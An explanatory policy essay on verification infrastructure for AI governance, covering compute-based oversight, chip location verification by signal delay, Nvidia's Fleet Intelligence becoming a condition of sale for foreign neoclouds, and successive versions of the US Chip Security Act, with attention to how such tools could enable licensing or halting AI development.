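# Verification infrastructure for AI agreements and the power to license or halt development

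## The argument and the terms it uses

Verification infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) is the tools, records and working arrangements that let outsiders check what a company or a state does with advanced AI. Examples are software that reports a chip's location, rules under which data centers disclose how much computing a customer has rented, and tests that government staff run on a model before its release. US officials want some of these tools to catch smuggled chips. Arms control researchers want them so that rival states could rely on each other's promises about AI. Chip makers offer a few of them to customers as ordinary maintenance software.

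Once tools for verifying AI agreements exist, an authority could also use them to decide who may develop AI, or to stop development altogether. Some people oppose the tools for that reason. Others want them because they think governments may one day have to stop AI development. Both groups are talking about latent enforcement capacity, meaning the power a system would give an authority to compel compliance if the authority chose to use it that way, whatever the system's builders intended.

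### Why chips are the usual place to check

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Training takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in minutes, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for checking AI development at the chips on four properties: outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can exclude buyers, anyone can count chips and the operations they perform, and very few firms make the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, adds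 that training a leading model requires huge amounts of compute. The amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves in practice, times the seconds it lasts. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a run achieves 30 percent of that. At that rate, 50,000 H100s need about 78 days to perform 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). An inspector who knows how many chips a developer has had, and for how long, can therefore estimate the largest model it could have trained without reading its code. The inspector cannot tell from the count alone whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

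TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so a scheme for checking them needs the cooperation of only a few companies. It could also exclude most computers, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centers.

Some of these advantages are shrinking. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability 3 to 60 times each year. At those rates, a tenfold saving takes between about seven months and two years. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Control over compute is therefore far more effective at limiting the training of the largest models than at limiting the use of existing ones.

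### Verifying, licensing and halting

Verification means checking that a party does what it has declared or promised. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its next training run will stay under 10²⁶ FLOP. To verify that, the regulator needs evidence that does not rest on the company's word, such as a chip count, power readings, the data center's records, or an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The regulator can verify the claim without having the power to stop the run. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

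Licensing adds a power to refuse. A regulatory license is legal permission to sell, rent or use chips or to develop a model. Licensing requires a law that forbids the activity without a license, an office that decides on applications, and a point at which a refusal has an effect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes such a point in a scheme where a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the firm renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. The board presents this as a reporting scheme and says it could enable a licensing system.

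An operating license is a digital key that a chip must hold and renew to run. Despite the name, it is separate from a regulatory license, since a government could issue regulatory licenses for chips that have no such key, and a manufacturer could build keyed chips in a country with no licensing law.

To halt development, an authority must refuse permission to everyone at once and keep refusing. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep this option open, describes what a halt would involve. States would ban training above a compute threshold, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers, check the chips there for forbidden training, track new chips from the factory, and let rival states verify all of it. They would also restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise let developers train dangerous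 models below the threshold. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, which no device in a chip can enforce.

In the same paper, Barnett writes that steering or slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. That seems right for the chips, but it is less true of the rest of the list, because a licensing office can work within one country and leave researchers alone. Barnett also concedes that governments that accept much lower assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports, would have less use for comprehensive monitoring.

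### The argument, step by step

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the US think tank R Street Institute, responds to proposals for worldwide surveillance of dangerous research, including one for tracking computing hardware. Thierer argued that such a system might not contain the feared catastrophes but would allow highly repressive state control over communications, movement and other activities. A LessWrong forum post, *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, sees the danger in the office that runs the controls. According to the post, whoever held that office would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and the controlled resource matters so much.

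Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (2025), applies this idea to US legislation on chip location. Kellerman writes that the government could subpoena exporters for the location data and, in wartime, could plausibly direct them to disable chips remotely. Kellerman connects this with what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence, in which a state that controls the hub of an economic network uses that control to coerce others.

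Supporters of the tools describe much the same mechanism. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe features in or attached to an AI chip that report on its use or limit it. They think technical research should create tools that governments and developers can later choose whether to use. Barnett calls tracking, monitoring and transparency "initial infrastructure" that would make restraint possible if anyone ever judged it necessary.

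Put in order, the reasoning is this:

1. A system built for research or voluntary use yields information about chips, training runs or models, and sometimes a channel through which somebody can act on them. (A technical premise.)
2. With the system in place, compelling developers costs an authority less than it did before. (Mostly technical, though the law also has to allow it.)
3. Some authority, now or later, will have a motive to compel them. (Political.)
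4. Building the system therefore makes licensing or a halt more likely. (The conclusion, which hides a further political assumption.)

Such systems yield information because that is their purpose. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends location features partly because they "could unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators". Systems differ in whether they also provide a channel of control. Software that its maker can change remotely might be able to stop a chip, for example, while a billing record cannot. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) defends optional monitoring software that works with the customer's knowledge and consent. It rejects hardwired kill switches, comparing them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This distinction is real, but it holds only as long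 as the software stays optional.

The claim that compulsion then becomes easier depends a good deal on function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified building it. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they can send bills and catch fraud. Ansari considers these records the most immediately available means of monitoring AI training. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, a feature designed for debugging. Ansari reports that engineers could adapt the counters by adding logic that caps operations at a level set by a license, but that the current counters would offer little resistance to tampering by a determined owner.

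Creep can also bring more people under a rule. Sastry and colleagues consider identity checks on customers who rent very large amounts of compute. They write that a skeptic might worry that even a high threshold will cover a sizable part of the industry as everyone's use grows. Consumer hardware raises a similar worry. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on the Astral Codex Ten blog, insists that nobody would take away the laptops people have now. But under Plan A, the proposal it discusses, governments might have to cap production of consumer hardware, redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both, if production were on course for about twice its current level. The author expects this in the mid-2030s at present growth rates.

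The largest saving may be time. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A government that started this work in a crisis would wait five and a half to eight years, while one whose chips already had metering could start by changing the law. Good monitoring also makes a halt less disruptive. Barnett points out that inspectors who can tell training from everyday use could forbid new training and let existing services run. States that did not trust the monitoring might have to power the chips off and lose those services as well.

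Nobody can prove that some authority will want to compel developers, but there are signs of motive. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That gives US officials a reason to track exports, but no particular reason to stop anyone training a model in California. A bipartisan US bill of July 2026 shows a motive closer to a halt. James (2026) reports in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to throttle or shut down a model that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. This power would apply to particular models and would not stop development across the field.

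Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the authority had held back because acting was too hard or expensive. A government that sees no reason to halt AI will not do it just because it has become easier. A sufficiently alarmed one will do it even when it is hard and expensive, by building what it lacks or by sending in the police. The system changes the outcome only for an authority that wants compulsion enough to use it once the system makes it easier, but not enough to use it otherwise. Any estimate of how many governments are in that position, and when, is a guess.

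Verification might even make some compulsion less likely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if regulators could see where chips had gone, they would have less need to extend export controls to more countries. In the same passage, they also imagine regulators deactivating chips that turn up in forbidden countries. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) concede that the measures they list would significantly expand governmental authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require far more invasive measures.

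### Information is not control, and states can already coerce

A signal showing that a chip is in Singapore does not shut the chip down, and supporters of location checks emphasize this. In *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the US legislation that Kellerman criticizes, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the text may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, a lock that stops a chip from working outside permitted places. The current state of engineering also lends some support to this reply. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates enforcement built into the chip among the least mature, whereas cloud records are ready to use now.

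Often, though, authorities mainly lack information. Barnett and colleagues observe that authorities must know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down; once they know, an ordinary court order may be enough. A reporting tool can also gain a lock later. O'Gara and colleagues say that location reports could either just inform regulators or work together with geolocking, and Barnett recommends requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function, which would combine the report and the lock in one device. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points to a provision of the bill that would have the Commerce Department assess further mechanisms, including some that slow or disable a chip. So the reply works well for a given tool as it stands, but less well as a forecast of what the tool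 will become.

The other common reply is that a state can coerce a developer without any of this. The shutdown bill of July 2026 would enforce its orders with fines. Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down AI systems that run only in data centers is relatively straightforward technically. They give inspections and data-center-level monitoring or restriction their highest readiness grade, and mechanisms inside the chip their lowest. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, so a government with jurisdiction over them already has much of the power that critics fear.

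That is convincing for a developer with a known address in the country concerned, but much less so for smuggled chips, chips in other countries and chips held by many small owners. States have little power over such chips today, and these are the cases where a system that reports on chips or locks them would add most to a state's power. Kellerman's objection concerns such cases, since tracking and remote disabling would, on this view, give the United States power over chips all over the world for as long as American firms dominate their design.

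Thierer doubts that anyone can meaningfully control compute, because researchers can work on standard consumer hardware and code crosses borders easily. This is in slight tension with the warning about repression, since a system that cannot control compute would seem to offer little power to abuse. The two claims are consistent if the controls failed to stop dangerous AI but still heavily burdened everyone who complied.

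### Five questions to ask of a system

General arguments like these settle little about any particular tool. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers want kill switches although it is still unclear who would activate them, what that would do and when it would be justified. Those points and the premises above lead to five questions.

1. What does the system reveal, and to whom? Sastry and colleagues hope for technology that would tell a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps in a single bit. A live record of every chip's location and owner is a very different thing to hold, and it matters whether it stays with the owner, goes to the manufacturer or reaches the government.

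2. Can anyone use it to stop a chip, a training run or the release of a model? Any mechanism by which someone other than the owner can stop a chip from working is an off-switch, or kill switch. Sastry and colleagues warn that remote ones introduce security risks of their own, because an intruder could use them as well.

3. Who may lawfully order that? A technical ability without legal authority is worth less to a government that obeys its courts than to one that does not. Sastry and colleagues want statutes to limit which controls regulators may impose and what information they may demand, with judicial review and internal inspectors.

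4. How much of the hardware does it reach, or how many developers? A feature in next year's chips misses all those already in use. A license for the very largest training runs may apply to only a handful of companies, but those may be the ones that matter for a halt.

5. What does it cost to leave the system or dismantle it? An owner can delete a program but cannot easily remove a circuit, and a company that must report in order to buy chips can leave only by giving up the chips. Good verification pushes this cost up. Barnett wants location checks to be always on and tamper-resistant, because an owner who can switch a check off can also hide a chip.

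## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: an optional tool becomes a condition of sale

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI. In December 2025 it announced software that customers could use to monitor those chips in their data centers, and presented it as optional. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, by then named Fleet Intelligence, so that they could show US export officials where their chips were. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Congress had not passed a law requiring this, and Nvidia made the rule itself while under heavy political pressure.

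### From uptime to export audits

Nvidia had good reason to make its first promises emphatic, because buyers who believed China's accusations about its chips would look for another supplier. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US export limits. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's allegation that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

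Four months later, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was running in. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately but not released it, and installing it would be optional for customers. Reuters already described it as a possible way to keep chips out of countries covered by US export bans.

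Within days Nvidia announced the product publicly and presented it as a way for data center operators to catch power spikes, hot spots and failing parts across a fleet of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs. The announcement did not mention smuggling. It repeated that Nvidia's GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, in line with the company's statement against off-switches earlier that year. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that optional software might do little to stop smugglers.

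Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free to customers with its data center chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia named the cloud companies Lambda and IREN as early users. Its long launch post again did not mention export controls.

Nvidia began requiring Fleet Intelligence in November, in two steps. On November 6, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could apparently still decline and forgo partner status. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. The customers' records would support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce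 Department agency that administers export controls.

| | Nvidia, December 2025 | Nvidia, November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | "an opt-in, customer-installed service" | "NVIDIA will require Fleet Intelligence" for neoclouds outside the US |
| Purpose | "boost GPU uptime across computing infrastructures" | "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" |
| Data | "customer managed and customizable" | customers can "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" |
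| Power over the chip | "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations" | no change announced |

The technical promises in the left-hand column may all still be true. The software reads and does not write, and Nvidia has announced no switch. But the tool is no longer optional for one class of customer, and a second party with the power to punish those customers can now read data they were supposed to manage themselves. This would be a considerable change for a cloud company in Malaysia, even though an engineer might find almost no difference between the two versions of the product.

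### What the software reports

To use Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent automatically sends telemetry to a portal on Nvidia's own cloud service. These readings cover power, temperature, errors, memory traffic, the links between chips and how heavily each chip is working. In the portal, the customer sees an inventory of its whole fleet, which it can sort by physical site or cloud location.

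Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, and customers can write its output to a local file to see what it collects. This transparency is a safeguard against hidden functions, but it doesn't show what happens to the readings after they reach Nvidia.

The readings also reveal more than a location check needs. Anyone with months of inventory and utilization data could roughly estimate how much compute a cluster has used. Nvidia mentions only identity and location as matters for the auditors in its November 30 announcement, so this use is possible but has not been reported.

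Attestation is the part that makes the inventory hard to fake. Without it, a customer could feed the portal invented readings from chips it had already sold on. The check runs daily or on demand, and Nvidia describes it roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration while it is running.
2. The measurements receive a digital signature based on a certificate stored in the device, which traces back to Nvidia.
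3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares the evidence with reference values, which Nvidia generated when it built the firmware.
5. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the result appears in the customer's inventory.

A pass is evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip produced the answer and that nobody has altered its firmware. It does not show where the chip is. Nvidia also owns both the reference values and the checking service, so an export official who relies on the result is relying on the company whose sales the official oversees.

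Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of data center chips, but attestation works only on the last two. An owner of H100s, which are Hopper chips, can therefore use the service to report their temperature but not to prove that they are genuine. This limit seems to come from the service rather than the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location checks with authenticated replies on H100s, so Nvidia could presumably extend attestation to them.

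### Location from signal delay

A chip can provide evidence of its location without a satellite receiver. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby.

Let *d* be the distance from the server to the chip, *t* the time for the round trip and *v* the speed of the signal. In time *t* the signal covers the distance at least twice, so 2*d* ≤ *v*·*t*, and therefore

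*d* ≤ *v*·*t*/2

In optical fiber, *v* is about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km of the server, and each further millisecond adds another 100 km. Radio links are faster than fiber, so a more cautious official would use the vacuum speed, which gives 150 km per millisecond.

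The reply time gives only a maximum distance, because indirect cable routes and delays in network equipment make a chip look farther away than it is. Suppose a chip is 50 km from the server, the cable between them is 80 km long, and the network equipment adds 0.4 milliseconds. The signal spends 0.8 milliseconds in the cable, so the round trip takes 1.2 milliseconds, and the official can conclude only that the chip is within 120 km. A slow reply is therefore very weak evidence of where the chip is, since it could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one next door behind a congested router.

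Transformer gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Hong Kong is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply over fiber. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. That rules out China, though not Singapore or southern Thailand. With several servers, an official can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 such servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

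Estimates of that accuracy differ, partly because they measure different things. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) repeats a figure of about 20 miles at best, which Tech Times had attributed to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, puts it at about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, gives a median of about 60 miles in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling*. Measured from a single server, these distances correspond to round trips of about 0.3 to 1 millisecond. Even accuracy of 20 miles is not enough to reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, but it should usually be enough to identify which country a chip is in, except near borders. Johor Bahru in Malaysia,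 for instance, is well within 20 miles of Singapore.

Export control mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in. CSET found signal timing more cost-effective than physical inspection and recommended backing it up with a small number of inspections. Nvidia's November program nominally includes both, since the company says it will keep checking customer sites after shipment.

It is less clear how far Fleet Intelligence itself relies on timing. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, following the Reuters report, said the feature would use delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the finished tool in similar terms. Nvidia's own launch post describes attestation in detail but does not mention timing. If the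 reported location came only from the site under which a customer had enrolled its machines, an auditor would have a signed list of chips but no verification of where they were.

### What a correct location leaves out

A chip can be in its licensed location and still do work that the license was meant to prevent. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. Signal timing helps with the first. A company in Shenzhen can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPUs will pass every location check while they train its model. Senators were complaining about this practice in December 2026, and a BIS rule on remote access had addressed it two weeks before Nvidia's announcement.

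The system also can't detect chips that never enroll, but it can make their absence noticeable. If Nvidia sold a neocloud 10,000 GPUs and only 7,000 report, an inspector knows which customer to visit. The other 3,000 may be in China, in a warehouse or switched off, and the inspector would need a visit or other evidence to find out which.

Determined opponents can also attack the evidence. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* notes that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the keys that prove its identity. The records are therefore less reliable against a state-backed smuggling ring than against an ordinary careless or greedy reseller, which is one reason to keep some human inspections, as CSET recommends.

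### Where the compulsion came from

Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU. A neocloud that wanted no more chips could delete the agent, and its machines would run as before. But Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that deletes the agent, and this power over supply made the monitoring tool compulsory.

Nvidia had acknowledged by the spring of 2025 that a location-reporting system would be feasible, according to AI Frontiers. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, says the company told him the same in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled the reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", and added that Nvidia never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so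 Foster is the only source for the private conversation. Meanwhile, the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, was calling the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible".

Refusing supply works so well because demand for the chips exceeds production. A neocloud that Nvidia turns down loses the chips it needs to grow, while Nvidia can sell them to the next company in line. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US rules would slow business with honest customers and vilify a whole region. But with no inspector or court pressing him, he said that if promising to install the tool would help get customers approved for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

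The monitoring requirement was one of several conditions Nvidia was attaching to its chips at the time. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that neoclouds must now name their customers, and state how much capacity each one needs, before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can reportedly also take chips back if the intended data center falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published these terms. If the report is right, the customer lists fill part of the gap left by location checks, because Nvidia learns who intends to use the chips as well as where they will be.

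Nvidia's right to reclaim chips reportedly applies when construction is late, not when a buyer refuses to be monitored. It sounds closer to an off-switch than anything in the software, but Nvidia would have to enforce it through a contract and physically collect the chips. The right matters because it leaves the buyer with a less secure hold on the hardware than an ordinary sale would.

Other measures show how quickly one company's decision can affect supply. Faisal reports that Nvidia refused to sell to customers who rent more than half their GPU capacity to Chinese firms, and that some distributors refused customers who rent any capacity to such firms. Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new export rules. This instruction interrupted deliveries to all four countries and required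 no telemetry.

Nvidia also has financial leverage over neoclouds, having disclosed up to $32 billion in potential purchasing commitments to them. These take effect only if the operator secures financing, builds the infrastructure and wins Nvidia's approval. An operator that depends on such a commitment to reassure its lenders has another reason to accept whatever software Nvidia asks for.

This looks a good deal like licensing. Nvidia collects applications, examines the applicant's customers and can refuse, with consequences for the applicant. However, no law forbids running AI chips without permission. Nvidia didn't need one because a seller can generally choose its buyers, but without one, a refused neocloud may lawfully buy chips from a competitor or on the resale market. The neocloud also has fewer protections than an applicant to a government office, which would normally have to give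 reasons and face appeals.

Refusing to supply chips is a slow way to halt AI development because it doesn't affect the chips companies already have. If Nvidia stopped all sales tomorrow, existing clusters could keep training models for years, although their owners would fall behind their plans. A location record partly addresses this, because an authority could use it to find existing chips and, if it has jurisdiction there, send someone to turn them off.

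How much power the requirement confers depends on several terms that are still unknown. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers, what happens to an operator that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data beyond its audits.

Which chip models the rule covers matters because Hopper chips cannot yet use the service's attestation. If the rule includes them, much of the record will rest on weaker evidence, but excluding them would miss hardware that neoclouds have been buying for years. Nvidia has not spelled out what would happen if an operator refused the tool. The natural reading is that Nvidia would stop selling to that operator, and Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying, but Nvidia might only issue a warning or withdraw partner status.

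Data sharing is the most consequential of the four. In an audit, an official asks a particular company for its records, and the company knows about the request. A standing feed would let BIS see where foreign AI capacity is in real time. Because the telemetry already goes to Nvidia's cloud, moving from audits to a feed would require an agreement or a legal order but very little engineering.

### Function creep or a response to smuggling?

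It is easy to argue that this is function creep, since Nvidia introduced the software as optional maintenance in December 2025 and was requiring it for export enforcement by November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider program departed from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Customers who installed the software early, trusting that it was a voluntary aid to uptime, helped build the base of more than 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia now presents to Congress as proof that the software works.

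That story is weakest on the tool's original purpose, because export enforcement was among the expected uses from the start, although Nvidia emphasized fans and power supplies. In 2024, IAPS had proposed using timing signals to catch smugglers, and Reuters had linked the location feature to smuggling before Nvidia described the product. The main change within the year was that using the tool became compulsory.

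Plenty of evidence also suggests that the United States would have tightened enforcement without Fleet Intelligence. The estimate Tavenner cites for chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the number of GPUs the tool covers, and equals the compute of one or two leading AI supercomputers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes by which restricted Nvidia chips were likely still reaching China, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. According to the research group Epoch AI, US prosecutors had charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

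The US government had already begun tracking hardware without waiting for Nvidia's cooperation. Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments* reports that US agencies had hidden tracking devices in high-risk shipments of servers, including some made by Dell and Supermicro. Those devices track the box rather than the chip, and an attentive smuggler can find them.

So some form of location checking was probably coming, but it is less likely that it would have come in this form or this fast without existing software. Metering built into new chips would take years to arrive, according to the estimate that Ansari cites. Nvidia went from a regional condition for partner status to a requirement covering every neocloud outside the United States in 24 days, at least on paper, because its software agent already existed, ran on chips the company had already sold and was free to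 customers. Without the agent, Nvidia could have offered lawmakers more site visits and a promise to develop something. This fits the general argument that a ready-made tool makes it easy to compel its use when somebody wants to.

Nvidia announced the requirement at an uncomfortable moment. Its board had reportedly forced its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign in November and reinstated him 11 days later, and lawmakers were investigating the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. The day after the announcement, House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. On December 3 he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he conceded there that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with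 export controls.

The new program did not end the pressure. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If perpetual oversight became policy, a tool that covers only foreign neoclouds would look like a first step.

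Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went beyond smuggling and told the hearing that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence." She promised to fight for that in the next Congress, then set it aside, arguing that people who disagree about regulating AI can still agree on keeping it from the Chinese military. Nvidia's rules also keep the two aims separate for now, since the requirement applies to a neocloud in Johor that has never broken a rule but not to one in Texas, whatever the size of the model it trains.

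## The Chip Security Act: location checks and proposed operating licenses

No statute backs Nvidia's monitoring requirement, so the company can withdraw it at any time. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on May 15, 2025. Foster, the Illinois Democrat who later described Nvidia's private assurances, was among the original sponsors. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require some means of checking that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden destination. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

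### What Commerce could require

The bill's sponsors have rewritten it several times. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a detailed recent version, which Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House defense bill. Under that text, a "chip security mechanism" could be any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer said the chips would be
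- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable
- a signal-based check, in which a trusted server times the chip's reply
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The attestations here are a company's legal statements, not messages that a chip signs cryptographically. The company must also show that it keeps continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a large American cloud provider might only have to sign a statement about its data center in Ireland, while a small neocloud in Malaysia might have to run location software.

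Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware off the site beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, but the criticism is fair, because under the bill's wording Commerce could order either surprise visits or scheduled annual ones.

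The bill identifies the chips it covers by their export control codes, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The May 2025 version used the codes alone, but the June 2026 text covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, and excludes ordinary central processors and chips that route network traffic. The requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A GPU that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2024 would therefore need no mechanism until its owner re-exported or transferred it. The bill also would not apply to chips in the United States, so it would give Commerce no new power over a training run in Texas.

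### From May 2025 to June 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version gave Commerce more time and discretion than the original, and Huizenga's June text loosened the requirements further.

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Chips must have location verification | Chips must have a mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own report to Congress recommends |
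| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for license holders | Commerce's final rule "includes" them | Commerce's final rule "may include" them |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years, then yearly for three more |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It "shall" require it within two years | It "may" require it within two years | It "may" require it within two years |

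Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill becomes law, which would be late 2030 if Congress passes it in December 2026. Rehman thinks AI is moving much too fast for this timetable.

The largest change is in the study. The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", which are ways to check what a chip is computing, and methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. An off-switch is one such method. Commerce would also have had to consider which mechanisms would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" it thought appropriate, and then require the ones it chose. Under the original bill, Commerce could therefore have gone from requiring location checks to requiring off-switches, and possibly inspection of training runs, without another vote in Congress.

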